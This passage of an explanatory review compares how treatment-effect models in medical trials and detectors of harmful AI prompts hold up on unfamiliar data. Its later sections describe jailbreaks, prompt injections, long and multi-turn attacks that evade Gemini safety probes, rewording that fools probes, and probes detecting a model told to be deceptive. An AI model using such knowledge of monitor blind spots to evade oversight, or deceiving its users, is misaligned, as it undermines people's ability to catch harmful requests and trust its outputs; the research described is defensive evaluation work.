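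*Heterogeneous treatment effects of intensive glycemic control on major adverse cardiovascular events* (Edward, Josey and colleagues, 2022) also used the combined trials and found eight subgroups in which treatment had different effects on heart attacks and strokes. In one subgroup, the benefit was statistically significant in each trial separately. The same objection applies, and the researchers note that turning a forest into a single tree can lead to overfitting.

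### A third trial

Testing the seven subgroups properly would require patients from another trial. ADVANCE, which compared intensive and standard control in 11,140 patients, is an obvious candidate because it recorded all four characteristics used in the new tree. *Haemoglobin glycation index and risk for diabetes-related complications* (van Steen, Woodward and colleagues, 2018) has already used ADVANCE to test the glycation index, but not the subgroups from either tree.

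They found the opposite of the ACCORD result. Among the third of patients with the highest index, 9.5% died on intensive control and 12.5% on standard control. After adjustment for other characteristics, intensive control reduced the rate of death by 26% (95% interval 9% to 39%). It had no clear effect on mortality in the other two thirds. The high-index group had 406 deaths, which makes this a much stronger test than VADT.

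A high index meant something slightly different in the two trials, however, because van Steen and colleagues predicted HbA1c with a formula fitted to ADVANCE's own patients. For someone with a fasting glucose of 140 mg/dL and an HbA1c of 7.8%, ACCORD's formula gives an index of −0.3 and ADVANCE's gives +0.5, so that person would be in the lower-index group in ACCORD and the high-index group in ADVANCE. *Standardizing the haemoglobin glycation index* (Hempe, Yang and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a single formula for all studies.

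The treatment differed too. Under the ADVANCE protocol, when a patient had an HbA1c above the target but a fairly low fasting glucose, doctors were supposed to adjust mealtime treatment and check that the tests were reliable. ACCORD's doctors intensified treatment whenever HbA1c reached 6%, and they used insulin more often. If intensive control harms high-index patients mainly when doctors pursue an HbA1c target without regard to glucose, both results could be correct for the treatment each trial tested.

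## Treatment-effect models that passed external validation

Some treatment-effect models have kept working in new patients. Two well-documented examples concern oxygen levels for patients on ventilators and the choice between two drugs for type 2 diabetes.

### Oxygen targets for ventilated patients

Doctors adjust a ventilated patient's oxygen supply to keep oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen) near a target. Too little oxygen damages organs, but too much can injure the lungs and other tissues. Martin and Grocott (2025) argue in *Heterogeneity of treatment effect* that the safest level probably differs between patients. For instance, extra oxygen may harm a brain recovering from cardiac arrest, while sepsis can leave tissues short of oxygen. Most trials have found no difference in average mortality between higher and lower targets, which could mean that the target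 hardly matters or that benefits and harms cancel out.

*Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults* (Buell, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on one of these trials and tested it on another.

| | PILOT (training) | ICU-ROX (testing) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients used | 1,682 | 965 |
| Location | One US medical centre | 21 units in Australia and New Zealand |
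| Years | 2018–2021 | 2015–2018 |
| Lower target | 88–92% | 91–96% |
| Higher target | 96–100% | 91–100% |

The researchers compared six algorithms by cross-validation within PILOT and kept the best, an R-learner. This method first predicts each patient's outcome from their characteristics, ignoring treatment. It then looks for the effect function $\tau$ that best explains what is left over, by minimising

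$$\sum_i \bigl[(Y_i - \hat m(x_i)) - (W_i - \hat e(x_i))\,\tau(x_i)\bigr]^2.$$

Here $W_i$ is 1 for patients given the lower target and 0 for the others, $\hat m$ is the predicted risk of death, and $\hat e$ is the chance of getting the lower target, about one half in this trial. Unlike a T-learner, an R-learner fits the treatment effect directly. Buell and colleagues modeled $\tau$ with boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

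They then ranked the ICU-ROX patients by predicted effect, divided them into thirds and compared deaths within 28 days:

| Target predicted to be better | Deaths, lower target | Deaths, higher target | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 32.7% | 38.9% | −6.1 (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Little difference | 28.7% | 28.5% | +0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Higher | 32.9% | 19.9% | +13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

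The observed effects were in the predicted order, and chance alone would produce differences this large between the thirds about once in 50 tests (p = 0.02). Most of the evidence comes from the patients predicted to need more oxygen, and the apparent benefit of a lower target in the first group could easily be chance. The c-for-benefit was 0.55 (interval 0.50 to 0.60).

The true differences are probably smaller than the table suggests. The effects in the first and last groups differ by 19 points, with a rough interval from 5 to 33. With so few patients, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 20 points, and a significant result will tend to exaggerate a smaller one. The model also did worse when the researchers swapped the trials, training on ICU-ROX and testing on PILOT. They attribute this to ICU-ROX's smaller size, which is plausible but untested.

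Buell and colleagues estimate that mortality in ICU-ROX would have been 6.4 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9) if every patient had received the target the model predicted would be better for them instead of a randomly assigned one. Derek Angus, a critical care specialist, wrote in an editorial that such a gain, if real and generalizable, would in theory save more lives than any previous advance in critical care (quoted in UChicago Medicine's *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators*). But this estimate is a model-based calculation, and no trial has yet assigned targets this way.

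The figure also looks high. About half the patients had already received the favoured target by chance. Based on the death rates in the table, giving it to everyone would have reduced mortality by about 3 points, from 30% to 27%. Mortality differs by an average of 6.4 points between the better and worse targets across the three groups, so the published estimate may compare the favoured target with the opposite one.

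#### Larger oxygen trials

UK-ROX, a trial of 16,500 patients in 97 British intensive care units, compared a 90% oxygen saturation target with usual care. *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35.4% of patients with the lower target died within 90 days, against 34.9% with usual care. The effect did not differ significantly between patients with sepsis, brain injury from lack of oxygen, other brain injuries or none of these, although the result for sepsis was in the direction the model predicts.

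These comparisons do not test the model, which combines many characteristics, including blood pressure, heart rate and age. UK-ROX also compared more similar treatments than PILOT did. Typical oxygen saturation was 93.3% with the lower target and 95.1% with usual care. Skrifvars and Aneman (2025) question whether a gap this small matters physiologically in *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study*. Even if the model is correct, it might show only small differences in effect in UK-ROX.

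UK-ROX is large enough for a much more precise test. With about 5,500 patients in each third, the margin of error on each effect would be about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 10 in ICU-ROX. Before seeing the results, the investigators planned a machine-learning analysis of how the effect varies between patients, but it doesn't appear to have been published by early December 2026. Nor do the results of Mega-ROX, an international trial with a planned 40,000 patients. A direct test would have to apply the existing model unchanged, because a new model fitted to UK-ROX could find different patterns.

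Evidence from other trials is mixed. *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine trials and found a possible survival benefit from lower targets after cardiac arrest, as the model would predict. But one of the two trials behind that result was PILOT, the source of the model's training data. In sepsis, where the model tends to predict more benefit from higher targets, lower ones made no clear difference to mortality and gave patients two more days off drugs that raise blood pressure.

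Research on the model continues. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *Machine learning to personalise oxygen therapy in the intensive care unit* (2026) describes a five-year, NZ$5 million programme whose team includes four of the researchers who built the model.

### Choosing between two diabetes drugs

Venkatasubramaniam, Mateen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity*, compared SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys remove more sugar, with DPP4 inhibitors, which help the body release insulin after meals. The outcome was easier to study than death because it was HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, six months after starting a drug.

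The training data came from 1,428 participants in two trials that had randomized patients to one drug from each class. The researchers fitted a causal forest of 5,000 trees and a penalized regression, using the same 11 characteristics for both. In the regression, the predicted difference between the drugs is a sum of separate contributions,

$$\hat\tau(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{11} f_j(x_j),$$

where each $f_j$ can be a gentle curve. The penalty shrinks these contributions, as in an elastic net. The regression therefore can't represent an effect that depends on a particular combination of age and weight, for example, but a forest can.

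The validation used the records of 18,741 UK primary care patients who had started one of the two kinds of drug. The table groups these patients by the predicted advantage of an SGLT2 inhibitor and shows the observed advantage in each group, with 95% intervals. Both are differences in HbA1c in mmol/mol, where 10 mmol/mol is about 0.9 percentage points.

| Predicted advantage | Regression: patients | Regression: observed | Forest: patients | Forest: observed |
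|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1,173 | 10.7 (8.4 to 13.0) | 0 | None |
| 5 to 10 | 4,503 | 7.6 (6.6 to 8.6) | 2,175 | 8.7 (7.3 to 10.0) |
| 3 to 5 | 3,517 | 5.0 (4.0 to 5.9) | 8,676 | 6.0 (5.3 to 6.6) |
| 0 to 3 | 6,128 | 2.3 (1.6 to 3.0) | 7,838 | 1.1 (0.4 to 1.7) |
| Below 0 | 3,420 | −0.3 (−1.3 to 0.7) | 52 | −10.3 (−29.3 to 8.6) |

(The paper's abstract gives somewhat smaller groups for the largest regression predictions, but similar observed effects.)

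The regression's predictions were close to the observed differences in most groups. It was less successful at finding patients who would do better on a DPP4 inhibitor. The two drugs worked about equally well for the patients it picked.

The causal forest also ranked patients correctly, but it underestimated how much the effect varied. Where it predicted an advantage of 3 to 5, for example, the observed advantage was 6. Most of the aspirin models had instead predicted more variation than the held-out patients showed.

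The primary care patients started with much higher blood sugar than the trial participants, and SGLT2 inhibitors had a larger average advantage among them, 4.5 mmol/mol compared with less than 2 in the trials. Applying the trials' average to everyone would have underestimated the benefit. The regression still performed well, probably because starting HbA1c was one of its most influential characteristics. This is covariate shift in a measured effect modifier, which a model can handle if it has learned how the effect depends on that modifier.

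#### Validation without randomization

Doctors had chosen the primary care patients' drugs, so the "observed" advantages are adjusted comparisons between different kinds of patient. Those on DPP4 inhibitors were older on average and had lower starting blood sugar. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues adjusted for these and many other differences, including kidney disease, earlier drugs and failure to take previous medication. Weighting patients by their estimated chance of receiving each drug gave similar results. Still, the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences could explain some of the findings.

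The agreement across the groups makes this bias less likely to explain the whole result. If patients on SGLT2 inhibitors were more conscientious, the observed advantage might be too large by a similar amount in every group. To produce a steady rise from about 0 to 11 mmol/mol, the bias would have to increase with the model's predictions. That could happen, for instance, if doctors selected patients differently at high and low blood sugar.

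Another concern is that the researchers excluded more patients for missing data than they kept. Of those excluded, 14,930 had no follow-up HbA1c and 8,136 had other missing values. Reweighting to account for missing follow-up did not noticeably change the calibration.

### Risk modelling and effect modelling

*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) examined how often treatment-effect models give credible results. It reviewed 65 reports, covering 162 trials, that cited the PATH Statement, a 2020 guide to predicting treatment effects.

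In risk modelling, the analyst first predicts each patient's risk of a bad outcome, often with an existing score. The analyst then divides patients into groups by risk, such as quarters, and compares the trial's arms within each group. An effective drug's absolute benefit usually grows with a patient's untreated risk, so the analyst can find variation in benefit without knowing which characteristics change the drug's relative effect.

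Effect modelling directly estimates how a treatment's effect depends on each patient characteristic, as the oxygen and diabetes models do. It can find patients who respond unusually to a drug even if their risk is average, but it creates many more opportunities to mistake chance for a real difference. The effect models in the review considered a median of 17 possible modifiers and as many as 58.

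To judge whether a claim of varying effects was credible, Selby and colleagues adapted four questions from ICEMAN, a checklist for subgroup claims:

- Did the researchers test only a few possible modifiers?
- Did earlier evidence support those modifiers?
- Did they avoid choosing cut-off points from the data?
- Does a statistical test make chance an unlikely explanation?

Each claim then received an overall rating from very low to high, with moderate or high counted as credible. Good performance in external validation usually raised a claim to moderate, even if the original analysis would have scored very low on its own.

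| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed varying effects | 23 | 31 |
| Claims judged credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

These percentages do not measure how often the models work in new patients. Risk modelling does well on the checklist almost by design, because it tests only one modifier, the risk score, which has strong support from theory and earlier research. Its predictions can still be wrong. Three of the reviewed analyses found a benefit only in patients at medium risk, and aspirin's benefit after stroke did not detectably change with risk.

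Only 10 of the 41 effect models had external validation. Selby and colleagues judged nine of these credible, compared with one of the 21 claims from effect models without it. The tenth used the International Stroke Trial, one of the two aspirin trials. The nine include the oxygen model and the diabetes regression. They cover only six treatment decisions, because three of the models concern diabetes drugs and two concern the choice between bypass surgery and stents. Passing external validation also helped earn the credible rating, so the nine are not fully independent evidence that external validation tends to succeed.

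The external validations also differed in strength. Some models were tested in another randomized trial, some in an observational cohort, and one in a later or geographically separate part of its own trial. One of the diabetes studies reversed the approach of Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues by building a regression on observational records and validating it in several randomized trials. It too found a large group who did better on SGLT2 inhibitors, which makes confounding a less likely explanation for the advantage seen in primary care.

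The review also found unstable results among the exploratory models. Two teams applied causal forests to the same pair of blood-pressure trials, and only one found that treatment effects varied between patients. Two analyses of a trial comparing the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin disagreed in the same way.

### What the successful models have in common

Several of the successful models allowed the treatment effect to depend on only a few variables, or used a penalty to limit how much it could vary. The bypass surgery model had two effect modifiers chosen in advance and passed validation in data from three other trials. Two studies in the review, the diabetes study and an analysis of corticosteroids for pneumonia, compared regression with machine learning in external data, and regression did better in both.

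The important modifiers were also recorded in both settings. In the pneumonia study, the effect depended mainly on C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. The researchers trained the model on six trials and tested it on two more, where it outperformed a risk model that left out the marker. Of the seven reports that used both approaches, this was the only one in which effect modelling added anything new. Selby and colleagues suggest that an effect model probably needs a strong modifier like this to improve on a risk model.

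Models may also transfer better when the treatments are similar. The diabetes model was developed and tested on drugs from the same two classes, whereas ACCORD and VADT had different blood-sugar targets and starting levels.

The oxygen model fits this pattern poorly because it used flexible boosted trees and the saturation ranges differed between its two trials. The ACCORD subgroups failed external validation even though they depended on just three characteristics, but an algorithm had selected those three from a much longer list. Too few models have passed to show which of these features mattered, or whether treatment effects simply varied more in the successful cases.

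Publication bias could also explain part of the pattern. Selby and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish models that fail validation, and their search covered only reports citing the PATH Statement, which two of them had helped produce. If 50 teams tested useless models, about one would get a p-value as low as the oxygen model's by chance, and that team would have the easiest result to publish. The planned UK-ROX analysis is less prone to this bias because its investigators committed to it before they knew the result.

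## Detectors of harmful requests tested on unfamiliar data

Companies that offer chatbots often run a classifier alongside the language model to flag requests that look harmful, which the company can then block or examine more closely. Some of these classifiers are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Others are probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the main model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes the text). Probes need very little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

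A detector is much easier to score than a treatment-effect model. People can label each test prompt as harmful or harmless, so the evaluator can count how many harmful prompts the detector missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. Prompts are also easy to collect, and with tens of thousands of them, a drop of a few points between familiar and unfamiliar data is too large to be sampling error. The drops between medical trials were rarely large enough to rule that out.

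### Leaving out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email). The harmless ones include office emails and ordinary questions to chatbots. Fomin recorded a language model's activations at the end of the user's message in each prompt, then trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

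With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation. It did just as well, at 0.997, on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. When Fomin switched to leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the AUC fell to 0.912. Three other models showed the same pattern:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
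| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The official test set's prompts come from the same source as the dataset's training prompts, so testing on them is another internal validation. This explains why the results agreed so closely with those from cross-validation.

The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the share of pairs in which the probe scored the harmless prompt above the malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase. The average also covers large differences between datasets. On one dataset of mixed prompts, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set but 69.1% when the dataset was left out of training. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset without having trained on it, while the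 probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Still, these probes kept most of their ability on unfamiliar data, unlike the antipsychotic models, whose performance fell almost to chance on a trial left out of training.

The 0.912 is less precise than it appears. Its published 95% interval runs from 0.911 to 0.915, but that accounts only for the choice of prompts. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 to test on, and a different 17 could have given quite a different result. Each left-out dataset also has its own classifier, so the figure compares scores from different classifiers. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even if both rank their own prompts well. Some of the loss may therefore come from inconsistent scales rather than an inability to recognise attacks. The loss is still real, because a company that has to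 set a single threshold for all its traffic would face a similar problem.

Fomin notes that the error rate measured on a left-out dataset could be higher or lower than the one a company would see in use, depending on how the datasets differ from real traffic. If several datasets were built the same way, for instance, leaving one out is a fairly easy test.

### Learning the source instead of the harm

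Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so in those eleven the dataset determines the label. If most of the emails in the training data come from a collection of harmless office mail, for example, a classifier can score well by treating the layout of an email as a sign of safety. This shortcut improves scores on a random split, just as using the quirks of each hospital's records does for a medical model, but it fails on malicious emails from other sources.

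Fomin first checked whether the activations contain enough information for such a shortcut. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features that are easier to interpret. So the shortcut is available, but this doesn't show that the detector uses it. Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from harmfulness, the signal the detector is meant to learn, because harmfulness helps identify the dataset when most datasets have only one label.

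The gap between cross-validation and leaving a dataset out of training was 12.5 percentage points of accuracy in five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. Knowing the dataset does not determine the label in these cases, so single-label datasets are only part of the problem. A classifier could also have learned wording that separates malicious from harmless prompts in one dataset but not in others.

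To find individual shortcuts, Fomin looked at the weight that the classifier gives each feature and how that weight changes when a dataset is removed from training. The retention of feature $j$ is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is its weight with all the datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. A retention near 1 means that the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama classifier, 14 had a retention below 0.5, which means that they lost over half their weight, or even changed sign, when one particular dataset was missing. But removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features seem to have taken over their role, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts caused the gap.

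Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify a prompt's dataset. Average accuracy on unfamiliar data fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points after removing 16 random directions. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Removing the dataset-identifying directions should have helped if they carried only irrelevant information. Fomin infers that the information identifying a dataset overlaps with the information identifying an attack, so it is hard to remove one without damaging the other.

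#### Rewriting the prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly whether probes use phrasing as a shortcut. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones, and the probes classified held-out prompts with more than 98% accuracy. They then asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous content of the harmful prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the same innocent content in a different style, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%. Both versions had innocent meanings, so the probes must have been reacting largely to the phrasing.

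The probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, usually exceeding 95% accuracy, so a high score on these datasets does not require any understanding of harm.

However, these probes had unusually narrow training, with only one source of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, so style may have been the easiest difference to learn. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, they caught at most 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and at most 43% in AdvBench, and some caught almost none. Fomin's Llama probe, trained on a much wider mixture, caught 43% in HarmBench and 91% in AdvBench when the collection being tested was left out of its training data.

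Some of that advantage came from training on a dataset similar to the test set. When Fomin left out HarmBench and AdvBench together, the share of their prompts that the probe caught fell from 71% to 45%. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point. The strictness of the test therefore depends on which datasets remain in training as well as which one is left out.

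#### Attempted remedies

Fomin tried seven ways of making the detector less dependent on its sources. The changes in accuracy on left-out datasets were all small:

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Remove the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset equal weight in training | −1.0 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
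| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Train the network to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Delete 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Reweighting may not have helped because it can't add kinds of prompts that none of the datasets contain. Fomin did not try every possible setting, so better versions of these methods might work better.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later changed what the probe reads. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the language model to classify it, then ran the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it does not affect the answer the user receives. On left-out datasets, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model that was already close to the maximum. Asking the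 model to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, worked about as well as asking whether they were malicious. David and Fomin say the method improves ranking and do not claim that it closes the gap.

### New prompts and different prompts

Another concern with public test sets is that a detector's developers may have trained it on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten publicly available detectors on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate detector overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, and Young describes it as the best at generalizing.

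These accuracies are hard to compare because 38% of the prompts in the public set are harmless, but only 7% in the new one. A detector that seldom flags anything gets nearly all the harmless prompts right and most of the harmful ones wrong, so its accuracy is lower on a set with few harmless prompts even if it treats new and old prompts the same way. Young's totals allow a fairer comparison on the harmful prompts alone. The results below are ranges because the totals do not show how each detector did on the ten harmless new prompts.

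| Detector | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard's 26-point drop is almost entirely due to the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop reflects worse detection, since the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by more than half.

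Granite-Guardian performed consistently across the two sets, but it was right about only half of the harmful prompts in each. Young reports that it wrongly allowed just 12.5% of harmful prompts, which suggests that many of its other errors were answers the scoring program could not read as a verdict. In 11% of cases it responded to the prompt like an ordinary chatbot instead of classifying it.

Qwen3Guard may have done worse on the new prompts because it had trained on the public ones, or because the two sets contain different kinds of prompt. The public prompts tend to be openly harmful, while Young wrote the new ones to be hard to detect, and many resemble ordinary workplace questions. Detectors can perform very differently on two kinds of prompt even when both are public. In Fomin's tests, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. That difference is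 larger than Qwen3Guard's drop, and it was not caused by the prompts being new.

*GuardNet* (2026) makes a similar inference about a detector from the company ProtectAI. The detector scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on a set that appeared after the detector's release, which the paper treats as evidence of memorization. But the second set consists of plain requests, and ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injections. Fomin found that the same detector caught 74% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests, so the score of zero may reflect what the detector was built to find rather than memorization.

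With 145 new prompts, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 8 points. Chance cannot explain Qwen3Guard's fall, but Granite-Guardian's 6.5-point drop is not clearly different from zero. The margin also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of new requests, but they were all written for one study, in styles expected to succeed. Young acknowledges that the results do not prove contamination and that a shift in the kind of prompt could produce the same gap. Testing the models on new prompts written in the same style as the public ones would separate the two explanations. If Qwen3Guard did well on those, its fall would more likely be due to the difficulty of the 145 prompts than to contamination.

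### Smaller drops and a changed rule

Some detectors' performance drops much less on unfamiliar data. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained four small text classifiers on 18 datasets and tested them on nine others. Their AUCs fell from about 0.99 on the familiar datasets to between 0.945 and 0.976 on the unfamiliar ones. The best classifier, based on the language model DeBERTa, caught 96% of harmful prompts from familiar datasets and 91% from unfamiliar ones.

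Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, fell much further, from 98% to 53%, partly because only 3.5% of the unfamiliar prompts were harmful, compared with 16% of the familiar ones. The published figures imply that the detector flagged about 0.4% of harmless prompts from familiar datasets and 2.9% from unfamiliar ones. If that rate had stayed at 0.4%, precision would have been about 89%. Most of the fall therefore came from a sevenfold rise in the false alarm rate, which barely shows in the AUC but would matter a great deal to a company with millions of harmless users.

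A test can also be external for the attacks but internal for the harmless prompts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's confidential instructions. The researchers left one family of attacks at a time out of training, and the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from a random split of a single pool. A detector that had learned to recognise that pool and flagged everything else would also have had a perfect score, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on other traffic.

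In all these tests, the prompts change while the definition of harm is supposed to stay the same, but in practice the definition can change too. A medical school and a children's website may want opposite decisions about the same anatomical picture. This is conditional shift, because the same input has a different correct answer. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained an image filter that reads the current policy along with the picture. Its accuracy was 86.3% under policies like those in its training data and 69.9% under policies it had not seen. People were 88% and 90% accurate on the same two sets, so the set with unseen policies was not harder in itself. Because the policy is part of the input, a new policy gives the filter an unfamiliar input instead of changing the correct answer to a familiar one, but the filter still has to generalize to it.

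### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind faced these problems when it developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier version of Google's model. The researchers built every test set to differ from the training and validation data, rather than splitting the data at random. For ordinary traffic, they trained on requests from one Google product and used requests from another for the rest, with only non-coding requests for validation and only coding requests for testing. They trained mainly on short prompts and constructed conversations, and kept very long inputs for the final test.

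Simple linear probes failed severely on long inputs. Users can give Gemini entire collections of computer code, and the long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request in a long document hardly affects the result. Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores +5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt with 100 of each, the average is +2 and the probe flags the prompt. If the same 100 harmful tokens are part of a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, compared with −1 without them.

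The researchers therefore changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they selected looks at every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}.$$

Here $v_j$ is the score for token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the importance the probe gives that token. The actual probe combines ten sets of these scores. In the example, the harmful passage contains runs of tokens whose scores average +5, however long the rest of the document is.

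| Detector | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Flagged, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as detector | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

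An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still averages over the whole input. It missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. The selected probe missed 3% of long attacks, even though it was not trained on any long inputs. The researchers chose it partly for its test results, so the 3% may be slightly too low, but selection could not account for an improvement of 85 percentage points.

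Looking for the highest score causes false alarms on long documents, because they have many passages that might look suspicious by chance. One design that kept the single highest-scoring token for each of its 20 sets of scores caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens seems to avoid most of these false alarms.

More varied training data also reduced missed attacks. Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data cut its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3% on long attacks and from 35.9% to 29.3% on multi-turn attacks. Training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for such long prompts do not fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

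Neither solved multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that start innocently and become harmful over several messages. The selected probe missed 26% of them even though its training data included constructed examples. It also missed 42% of the test prompts produced by automated red-teaming, in which another AI model writes attacks. A full language model used as the detector missed fewer of both kinds but still missed some, and a cheaper version, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, missed 55% of long attacks.

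The most economical arrangement used the probe to classify the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. The overall error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is sensible when attacks are rare, but it can hide a high rate of missed attacks. For example, the attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had an overall error of 3.5%, compared with 2.4% for the version trained on long inputs.

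Google used these findings when it put probes into the public version of Gemini. The published false-alarm rates were measured partly on real user traffic, but the test attacks came from experts and AI models, so the rate at which the probes miss real users' harmful requests could be higher or lower than in the tests. Attackers who adapt their methods to a particular defence can defeat it even if it does well on fixed tests.

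### Probes for deception

Researchers also train probes to detect when the language model itself is being deceptive. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five such probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They put each of 306 true facts in two short conversations. A system prompt told the model to be honest in one and deceptive in the other, but the answer text was the same in both. That text stopped before the end of the sentence, and the probes used only its activations, so they had to detect the model's apparent intention rather than a false statement.

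On held-out facts, the best probes had an AUC of 1.000. On two unfamiliar datasets combined, the best score was 0.722. The individual results were very different:

| Test data | Examples | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out facts | 20% of the original facts | 1.000 |
| AI Liar | 54 | 0.992 |
| Roleplaying | 742 | 0.706 |
| AI Liar and Roleplaying combined | 796 | 0.722 |

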